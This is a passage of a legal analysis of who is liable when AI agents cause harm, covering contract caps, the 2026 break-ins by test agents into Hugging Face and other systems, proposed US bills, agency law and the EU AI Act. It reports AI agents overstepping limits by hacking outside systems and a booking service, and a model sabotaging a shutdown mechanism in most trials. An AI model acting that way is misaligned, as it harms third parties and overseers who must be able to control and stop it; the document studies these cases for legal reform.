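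The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. It excludes purely financial losses, and its preamble says that discrimination alone does not trigger liability. The directive would therefore not help anyone the recruitment assistant is likely to harm, since it covers neither the rejected applicant's lost chance of a job nor the employer's €20,000 bill.

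### Contracts that leave the loss with the user

A company does not have to convince a court that its agent acted alone if the customer has already agreed to bear the loss. For example, OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month asks an agent to settle an invoice, and it sends $5,000 to the wrong account. Where the law allows such a cap, the subscriber could recover at most $240.

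The subscriber may not be able to recover the losses from the bank either. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would have to bear any losses themselves, ActuIA reports. The bank's position is understandable because it did not build the agent and cannot see the customer's instructions. But the customer is even less able than the bank to find out why the agent misread an invoice.

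The company argues that the user agreed to be responsible, whereas Air Canada argued that the software was responsible. The financial result for the company is much the same. This allocation of risk is sometimes reasonable. The employer that sets the recruitment assistant's budget could also have set a hard limit with its bank, and a large employer can negotiate terms that a consumer has to accept with a click.

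Contracts bind only the people who make them. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The person who lost the place never accepted the developer's terms, so a liability cap in those terms would not stop that person from suing the developer.

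Developers can still pass the cost on through an indemnity, a promise by the user to reimburse the developer for other people's claims. In a letter to Senate leaders, the research group LawAI recommended that Congress consider limiting powerful developers' use of indemnities. It also recommended joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover the full amount from any responsible party and leaves the parties to divide the cost afterwards. Without such a rule, the injured person may win a claim against a user who has no money to pay it.

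### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The argument that an AI system acted on its own is harder to settle in these incidents than in Air Canada's case, because nobody had asked for the break-ins and the victims had no part in the tests.

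The laboratories' own accounts describe a good deal of human error. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In its own report, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An organisation suing for negligence could use either statement.

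The argument is strongest in criminal law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on OpenAI's incident. The result, he said, would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession. But an employee who breaks into a computer usually knows they are doing so. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at the companies directed the agents to break in. Refusing to treat software as an actor puts responsibility on the company in a civil case, but in a hacking prosecution it may leave nobody who had the required intent.

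Lawyers disagree about how large this gap is. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the current hacking law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks only the first company could plausibly say it had no idea its agents might do this. He argues that after several incidents, a further one would be at least "knowing".

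Kajunju's point seems stronger for negligence than for hacking charges. A company can know that its agents can break into systems without knowing that one of them is doing so at a given moment. But the general knowledge is enough to make the next break-in foreseeable, which removes the strongest remaining part of the defence.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has no plans to sue OpenAI, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued on 29 September, alleging that the company had violated California's computer-access law. The group wants an injunction to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems and is not seeking damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". AB 316 may not help the group, because it covers harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents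 broke into someone else's systems.

Several members of Congress want to change the law. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, regards AI agents as products whose makers should pay for the damage. In a letter reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, he had already called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests. On 1 October he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law to make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable.

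As 葉 (2026) describes the bill in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), by contrast, the user is reckless in deploying the agent. The difference matters because if courts had to decide whether the software was reckless, the law would bring back the idea that software can be at fault.

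A "should have known" standard would close the gap in the hacking law, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. That is a low standard for a crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Any company that tests its models' hacking skills knows that they can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the company took reasonable precautions.

Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, for agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Claiming that an agent acted on its own would then not affect who pays. Two other proposals are closer to ordinary lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would class AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce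 Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the CLAIM Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

Supporters of liability expect it to make companies look for dangers before release, because companies would pay for the ones they missed. This works only if victims sue, and even a well-known victim like Hugging Face decided not to. At the hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans worried more about falling behind China. The White House preferred a voluntary safety commitment, which President Trump called "morally binding" and several AI executives had signed the day before.

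In Europe, the incidents revived an argument about the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission had proposed and then abandoned. It would have made it easier for people to prove fault when AI harmed them. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and other members of the European Parliament now see gaps in the law, while Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, considers the AI Act sufficient. The Product Liability Directive would not fill this gap, because it compensates people, not companies, and a model still under test may not yet be a product on the market.

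### Experiments on who gets the blame

Ohm's substitution relies on listeners blaming a company more when the noun is "employee". *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine, Rand and colleagues, 2020) tested whether wording has this kind of effect. The researchers began with a portrait made with AI that had sold at Christie's for more than $430,000. People who saw AI as more humanlike gave the system more of the responsibility and divided the credit differently among the humans involved. The researchers then described an AI system to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. Those given the agent description saw the system as more humanlike and assigned less of the responsibility to the artist who had used it.

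*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people, that compared a human with an AI system doing the same task. Participants blamed the two to a similar degree, but gave the human more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present and future duties.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports one correlational study and two experiments on moral wrongs involving AI. The more people thought of the AI as having a mind, the more they blamed it. This does not establish whether they blamed the company less, because people can blame an AI more and still blame the company just as much as before.

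The studies give fairly good evidence that describing AI as an actor increases the blame it receives, and weaker evidence that it reduces the blame people receive. None of them tested jurors who had heard a judge's instructions. The wording could still matter in a trial under AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI system acted on its own but does not stop a witness from saying that "the agent decided".

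Delegating to AI can also change how people behave before the AI acts. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Many were paid according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12 to 16% stayed honest when they could instead give a machine a general goal between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, without having to tell it to lie. An employer that tells the recruitment assistant to fill vacancies as cheaply as possible, and does not ask how, is in much the same position.

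## Whether AI agents need their own legal category

Disputes over AI agents have so far been about which person or company is responsible for the software. Some legal scholars think this approach will stop working as agents become more capable, and that agents will need a legal status of their own. Others think a new status would mostly help companies avoid paying.

Suppose an employer fills a job for an accountant and tells the recruitment assistant to stop advertising it. The software buys a €3,000 advert for the job anyway. The jobs website charged its usual price and had no reason to suspect a mistake. Who has to pay depends on the software's legal category:

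| Legal category | Whom the contract binds | Who pays | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product or instrument | The employer | The employer, which may have a claim against the vendor | Nothing |
| Electronic agent | The employer | The employer | The employer cannot escape the contract just because no person reviewed it |
| Agent in agency law | The employer, if the website reasonably believed the software had authority | The employer, or the website if it had no good reason for that belief | The software's apparent authority matters |
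| Actor with duties but no rights | The employer | The employer | Nothing here, but the software would have to refuse an illegal purchase |
| Legal person | The software | The software, until its money runs out | The website has to check whether its customer can pay |

Most US states already treat software as both an instrument and an electronic agent. The other three categories are proposals, and under two of them the website might not be paid.

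### Electronic agents in contract law

American lawyers dealt with software that makes contracts long before language models existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) is a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", without review by an individual.

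This definition doesn't require goals or planning. The official comments cite a bookseller's website that confirms orders and a carmaker's computer that orders supplies automatically. The recruitment assistant is an electronic agent when it buys adverts unsupervised, and the checkout page that sells them is one too. Massachusetts's version of the rule, the General Court's *Section 14*, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing.

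Despite its name, an electronic agent is not an agent in agency law. The comments call it a tool, and they make its user responsible for the results because a tool has "no independent volition of its own". Under section 9, an electronic record is attributed to the person whose act produced it, and a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent. According to the comments, this prevents anyone from attributing the record to a machine, "as opposed to the person operating or programing the machine". In 1999 the same business often did both, but with the recruitment assistant, the employer operates the software and the vendor programmed it. The comment does not specify which of them the record should be attributed to.

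The drafters expected that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly, so AI agents fit it fairly easily. The reasoning behind the definition applies less well to them, because the comments assume that a program can act only within its preset instructions.

UETA also has a rule for mistakes, but it covers only mistakes made by people. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that offers no chance to correct the order can cancel it if they promptly notify the seller and return the goods unused. The unwanted advert is the software's error, so the employer would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which rarely releases a buyer when the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

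### What agency law would change

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, says it excludes programs because they are not legal persons. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott describes a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

This makes employers responsible for some things they would not be liable for if an employee had done them. An employer is generally not liable for injuries that an employee causes on a "frolic", a venture of the employee's own. DeMott points out that a malfunctioning program cannot be on a frolic, even if neither its designer nor its user foresaw the malfunction. Reclassifying the recruitment assistant from an instrument to an agent could therefore reduce the employer's responsibility.

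Authority would start to matter in contract disputes. A principal has to honour a contract its agent had no permission to make if the other side reasonably believed the agent had permission and the principal's conduct encouraged that belief. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), Edison's company hired singers for recitals that compared live voices with its recordings. It had told its agent to make the singers' pay depend on each recital's revenue, but the agent promised to pay them regardless. The court held the company to the promise because unconditional pay was normal for recitals and the singers had no reason to suspect a limit.

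In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), however, a seller of scrap railway cars lost. The buyer, Albert Arillotta, had an email address at Recovery Express but no position there, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The court ruled that an email address did not give the seller good reason to think he could commit the company to the deal. It remarked that otherwise a night watchman with a company address could sign the same contracts as the president.

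If such software often buys adverts and the employer had connected it to an account on the jobs website, the website would be in the singers' position and should win. If the website had only an order from a company email address, its claim would look more like the railway company's. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the other side personally, but the recruitment assistant has no money, so the website would bear the loss.

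In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that courts could treat programs as their operators' agents without making them legal persons. They saw an advantage in having courts ask whether a program had authority to act. If the recruitment assistant ordered 10,000 adverts for one accountant job, the employer could refuse to pay because no sensible seller would believe the assistant had permission. A strict rule that users answer for whatever their tools do would bind the employer to all 10,000.

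### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) later reached much the same result without calling software an agent. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation, in July 2024. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality".

Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Without an agreement, an action counts as that of the person who used the system for that purpose. A surprising result is not by itself a reason to decide otherwise. When a business uses software that another company runs, a situation UETA's comments left unclear, the guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the unwanted advert, these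 factors point to the employer, which keeps any claim it has against the vendor.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits the rule. The other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or ought to have known that the user did not expect it. The employer would still have to pay for the single advert, because the website had no way to know, but would probably not have to pay for an order of 10,000. The drafters made the article optional because they thought existing contract law was adequate and did not want to interfere with it.

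The Model Law defers to the parties' own agreement, so much depends on what businesses write into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms for these contracts, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

Contract law can therefore deal with the unwanted advert whether or not anyone calls the software an agent. It doesn't help a rejected applicant, who has no contract with the vendor, and the Model Law expressly leaves liability to other rules. Arguments for a new category are stronger when the people harmed are outside the contract.

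### Arguments for a new category

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the concern in its discussion paper *AI and the law* (2025) that AI might cause harm for which no person or company is liable. The more independently a system acts, the harder it can be to prove that a particular person caused the harm or had the state of mind that an offence requires. The paper made no recommendations, but it mentioned legal personality for AI as a possible and radical answer.

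In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum imagined an AI that advises a trustee, a person who manages money for somebody else's benefit. The AI gradually takes over the decisions until the human only signs the papers. The law could then make the AI the trustee. One objection is that the AI could not compensate anyone for losses, and Solum replied that it could be insured. Another is that it might lack the judgement to handle events the trust's founder did not foresee. Solum treated this as a question about the AI's abilities that experience would answer.

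In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. It also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018. The Commission never proposed the status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself opposed legal personality for AI.

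More recent arguments concern deterrence. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, ask what would happen if a Walmart employee went on a killing spree and the law could punish only Walmart. The company seldom knows what its employees are planning and cannot watch them all the time, but an employee who fears punishment can choose not to kill. They think AI agents pose a similar problem. An agent that plans a poetry reading makes many decisions that its user never considers, and checking each one would defeat the purpose of delegating. If an agent pursues goals and needs money or computing power to reach them, a fine could change its behaviour whether or not it is conscious.

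Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, had gone further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They considered very capable AIs whose goals conflict with people's. If people are free to switch off such an AI or seize whatever it has, it gains little by cooperating, and people who expect it to resist have a reason to attack first. They argued that rights to own property, make contracts and sue would let both sides profit from trade, giving each something to lose by starting a fight.

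This argument concerns human safety and does not depend on AIs deserving rights. It requires that the AI has lasting goals and that people can still offer it something it could not simply take, so it does not apply to a recruitment assistant that stops when the vacancy is filled.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law give AI agents duties without rights, and that developers build agents to refuse illegal instructions. They worry about an AI "henchman" that does whatever its user asks, including crimes. A human assistant might refuse or call the police, partly from fear of prison. Most legal duties apply only to persons, so without the proposed legal change, a law-following AI would have no duties to follow. Under their proposal, the recruitment assistant would have to refuse an instruction to reject everyone over 40.

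This seems the least risky proposal for a new category, because the software needs neither property nor a bank account, and a legislature could keep its user fully liable. But it would be hard to apply because the law is often unclear. For example, lawyers have argued for more than three years about whether Workday is an "agent". An AI that refused every instruction that might be unlawful would refuse many lawful ones.

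### Arguments against personhood

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, as legislatures have done with companies. In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), they argue that it shouldn't, because the people behind the robot could use it to shield themselves from liability. An employer could put only €50 in the recruitment assistant's account, and the website could then recover only €50 of its €3,000 claim against the assistant.

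Creditors of human-run organisations have suffered this way too. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that propped up the price of tin, collapsed in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. It was a legal person, and the House of Lords ruled that its member states did not have to pay its debts.

Compulsory insurance would answer part of the objection, as Solum suggested. But the employer or the vendor would presumably pay the premiums, and a legislature could require either of them to insure the software without making the software a legal person.

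Liability for some wrongs depends on what the wrongdoer intended, so a company could avoid liability by handing the work to software that has no intentions. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging the software's conduct by objective standards and holding the people and companies behind it responsible. A court could presume that the foreseeable consequences were intended, ask whether the company took reasonable care, or impose strict liability.

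Strict liability would compensate the victim even if nobody could have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues could reply that it would not prevent further harm, because the company still does not know what its agent will do. That is a reason to penalise the agent only if penalties change how agents behave. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models adapt to changing legal penalties, but a model that responds to a fine described in a simulation may not respond the same way during a long task.

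*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), the newest attack on AI personhood, is broader and calls personhood "both unjustified and disastrous". Hoel and Aguirre argue that human-like rights require consciousness, which current neural networks are unlikely to have. They add that even a conscious AI would not have the right kind of consciousness, and that systems working in swarms make this problem worse. Their objection is weaker against the kind of personhood companies have, since companies are not conscious either. Hoel and Aguirre treat that kind separately, as a question of losing control of AI.

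### Which AI would be the person?

Any law that gives AI agents duties or property has to identify them, which is harder than identifying people. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI speed up the home internet connection. The AI creates 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheaper agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and no one will admit to running the copy that approved the connection.

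Victims and police need what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, which lets them trace an action to a responsible human. Penalties aimed at the AI itself also require "thick" identity, a way to divide the software into units that each pursue a coherent set of goals.

They use twins, Anna and Betty, to explain the second problem. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything and hand her property to Betty. A court would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one agent in the second, and it could not tell which case it faced without knowing what they want.

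With software, it is not obvious what the legal person would be. Suppose the vendor of the recruitment assistant runs one model for thousands of employers and starts a separate instance for each vacancy. If each instance is a person, the website has nobody to sue, because the instance that bought the advert shut down when it finished. If the model is the person, a claim over one employer's unwanted advert could use up money needed for other employers' claims. If the person is the model together with the employer's settings and stored data, the next update may make it a different person.

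Shutdown experiments give a little evidence about what AI systems treat as themselves. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Models that already resisted did so more often after the researchers told them the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But the warning may also have led the models to imitate stories about machines that fight to survive, so the result is weak evidence for deciding who should be liable.

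They propose to avoid having to count by creating the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners' names would be public. An act would be the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The AI managing the company could give other AIs limited use of the certificate. A manager that gave it to an AI with different goals might lose the company's money, so managers would be careful, and companies with careless managers would fail. Over time, according to the theory, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with consistent goals.

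In the case of the unwanted advert, the website could use the certificate to find out whom to bill. The A-corp would owe the €3,000, and its owners could also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. If they could not, the website would get only what the A-corp had, and the owners would still be shielded from liability. The theory about careful managers is also unproven. It depends on AIs caring about the company's future, and a short-lived instance may have nothing to lose. Enough A-corps would also have to fail for the reckless ones to disappear, and outsiders would pay for some of those failures.

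The public register and the certificate look more useful than legal personhood. A legislature could require both for AI agents that ordinary companies own. A website could then identify the employer behind an order without anyone having to decide how many AIs took part.

### State bans on AI personhood

By September 2026, four US states had banned legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators have introduced such bans in 12 states. Tennessee's law, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025) lists as Public Chapter 781, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the state's code.

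Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. In September, Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

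The early bans on AI legal personhood were mostly about things other than AI. Idaho's law predates ChatGPT and also covers animals and the environment. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traces a Washington bill to a vote in Everett that gave a river legal rights. The bill listed AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

Newer bills focus on AI and make broader claims. Missouri's *HB 1746* would declare AI systems "non-sentient" for all purposes of state law and bar them from marrying. A legislature can deny software a bank account without settling whether it is conscious, and declaring that it is not conscious adds nothing to the liability rule.

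The bans on legal personhood for AI change little for now, because AI does not have it. According to AI Frontiers, they mainly stop judges from recognising AI as a legal person, and they do not settle whether AI is a product or a service. An employer in Tennessee would owe the website €3,000 with or without the new law.

Critics object that the bans last indefinitely while the technology changes. The Regulatory Review suggests that they should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. AI Frontiers favors narrower bans on particular rights, such as voting, since a company could otherwise create many voters by copying its AI. Legislators can repeal a ban at any time, so critics may overstate the harm of passing one early. A court could also strike one down. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation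 of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

The bans also leave a loophole because they do not cover whether software may run a company, which is already a legal person. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that other kinds of business entity can already operate under a program's control. An employer that wanted the recruitment assistant to have its own bank account might need only a lawyer willing to set up such an entity. Hoel and Aguirre's recommendations would close this loophole by requiring natural persons to stay in control.

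## AI agents under the EU AI Act, which does not define them

The EU AI Act regulates "AI systems". It does not define AI agents, and it neither grants nor denies them a legal status. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call the lack of a definition deliberate. Lawmakers wanted to define AI systems by what they do, so that they would not have to rewrite the definition each time engineers built AI differently.

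### The seven elements of an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system by seven elements, which officials explain in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The recruitment assistant has all of them:

1. **It is machine-based.** All software is.
2. **It has some autonomy.** The Commission requires only "some degree of independence of actions", which excludes systems that people operate entirely by hand. The assistant works out its own ranking, so it qualifies even if a manager approves every rejection.
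3. **It may adapt after deployment.** The word "may" makes this element optional. An assistant that never learns from use still qualifies.
4. **It has objectives, explicit or implicit.** The assistant's objective is to fill a vacancy.
5. **It infers how to generate outputs.** Its developers used machine learning, or encoded expert knowledge for it to reason with, instead of writing every rule themselves.
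6. **Its outputs include predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.** A score is a prediction, an email is content and a shortlist is a recommendation.
7. **Its outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.** The assistant's emails reach applicants, and its orders reach a jobs website.

The inference element excludes most software. The Commission's guidelines exclude ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards and forecasts that only repeat an average. They also exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules, although elsewhere they count "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques. A spam filter trained on labelled emails is an AI system. The definition can therefore exclude a program that plans ahead and include one that only labels messages, so it has little to do with agenticness, the degree to which a system has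 an agent's properties.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it usually has an interface. The document uses the word "typically" because people call different kinds of product "agents". It also describes the Commission's regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

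Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, still said only that agents were covered "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*).

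Lagodinsky's doubt looks weak for a product like the recruitment assistant. It has some support in the wording, because the listed outputs do not include actions, but the list is open-ended because it begins with "such as". The Commission also describes a decision as an automated process that produces an outcome in the system's surroundings without human intervention, and ordering an advert fits that description. Nannini and colleagues add that the seventh element captures what separates agents from software that only writes text.

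### Why high-risk status matters more

Qualifying as an AI system matters little by itself. According to the European Commission, the "vast majority" of such systems face no requirements under the Act.

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk uses, so they can miss agents that behave erratically in other settings. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, let employees talk it into steep discounts and offered to deliver products in person. A later version did better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Running a vending machine is not a high-risk use, so the Act's main duties would not cover this agent, though they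 would cover a much simpler program that scores CVs.

A system can become high-risk by two routes. One is for AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as machinery, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The other is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
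- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

Only the uses listed within each area count. In recruitment, these include placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a new Act.

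Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which the provider has to settle before putting the system on the market. The 2025 guidelines distinguish this purpose from the system's objective, the goal it works towards internally. An agent's objective can easily differ from its intended purpose. If a manager tells a general office agent to fill a vacancy, its objective becomes recruitment, but its intended purpose is still the one the provider gave in its manuals and advertising.

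### Exemptions for minor tasks

A system with a listed use can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make

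The provider of an exempt system does not have to prove separately that it is safe, so the European Commission interprets the conditions for exemption narrowly in its draft guidelines of May 2026. An exempt system must not materially influence the outcome. Sorting school applications by the grade each child is applying for is a narrow procedural task, but marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" is not, because it involves judging their value. Finding the relevant law for a benefits official is preparatory, while recommending whether to grant the benefit is not.

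A system that profiles people cannot use any of the exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work. Scoring people as candidates is profiling, though grouping them by age or height is not necessarily. The rule also covers people other than applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, software that checks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions loses its exemption because it profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

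The draft also addresses vendors that split a system into parts to avoid the rules. A vendor could divide the recruitment assistant into a CV reader, a scorer and an emailer, then claim exemptions for the reader and the emailer. The Commission would treat all three as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and it explicitly applies this test to agentic systems. This largely settles how to classify the rejection email, which is part of a high-risk system if the same system helps choose who receives it.

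The draft is less clear about harmless agents. One paragraph applies the combined test to agentic systems only when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, but another could be read as denying the exemption to any component of an agentic system. Under that broader reading, software that schedules interviews would be exempt on its own but high-risk as part of an agent that also books rooms. The narrower reading is more likely because it fits the stated aim of preventing circumvention. But if the final version keeps the broad wording, calling a product "agentic" could bring it more duties even if it did nothing more dangerous.

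A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments to the Act simplify registration, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026). National authorities can overrule the provider's assessment and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### Agents sold for no particular purpose

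Intended purpose is harder to apply to a product that can do almost any office task. A vendor that advertises an agent as a way to "get more done" has not specified recruitment or any other use listed in Annex III, so on a literal reading the Act's main duties would not apply to the agent.

The European Commission's draft closes this gap by presuming that broadly marketed systems are also intended for high-risk uses. Applied strictly, this would make many general-purpose agents high-risk, including agents that nobody uses for hiring. That would be over-inclusive, but vendors could avoid it fairly easily by excluding high-risk uses in all their materials. The rule may therefore lead to more of these exclusions than agents classified as high-risk. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version.

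Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This could apply to an employer that uses an office agent to rank job applicants even though the vendor has properly excluded recruitment. It is unclear whether typing "rank these 400 CVs" is enough to change the purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

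The 2026 amendments could leave such an employer having to prove the safety of software it did not build and may be unable to inspect. The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, normally requires the original provider to help the new one by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. But a provider that has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one does not have to cooperate or hand over the documents. The exclusion that keeps the vendor out of the high-risk rules can thus also release it from helping, which is fair to a vendor whose customer ignored a clear warning.

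### Three descriptions of the recruitment assistant

The recruitment assistant's duties depend on which product the vendor says it is selling:

| Description | Status | Vendor's main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office agent, with high-risk uses consistently excluded | Not high-risk | Transparency about AI interactions and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| General office agent, with no exclusions | High-risk, under the draft guidelines | All the high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
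| Tool that sorts applications by vacancy | Exempt from high-risk status | Document the exemption and register the system | 2 December 2027, when the classification rules begin |
| System that ranks candidates | High-risk | All the high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |

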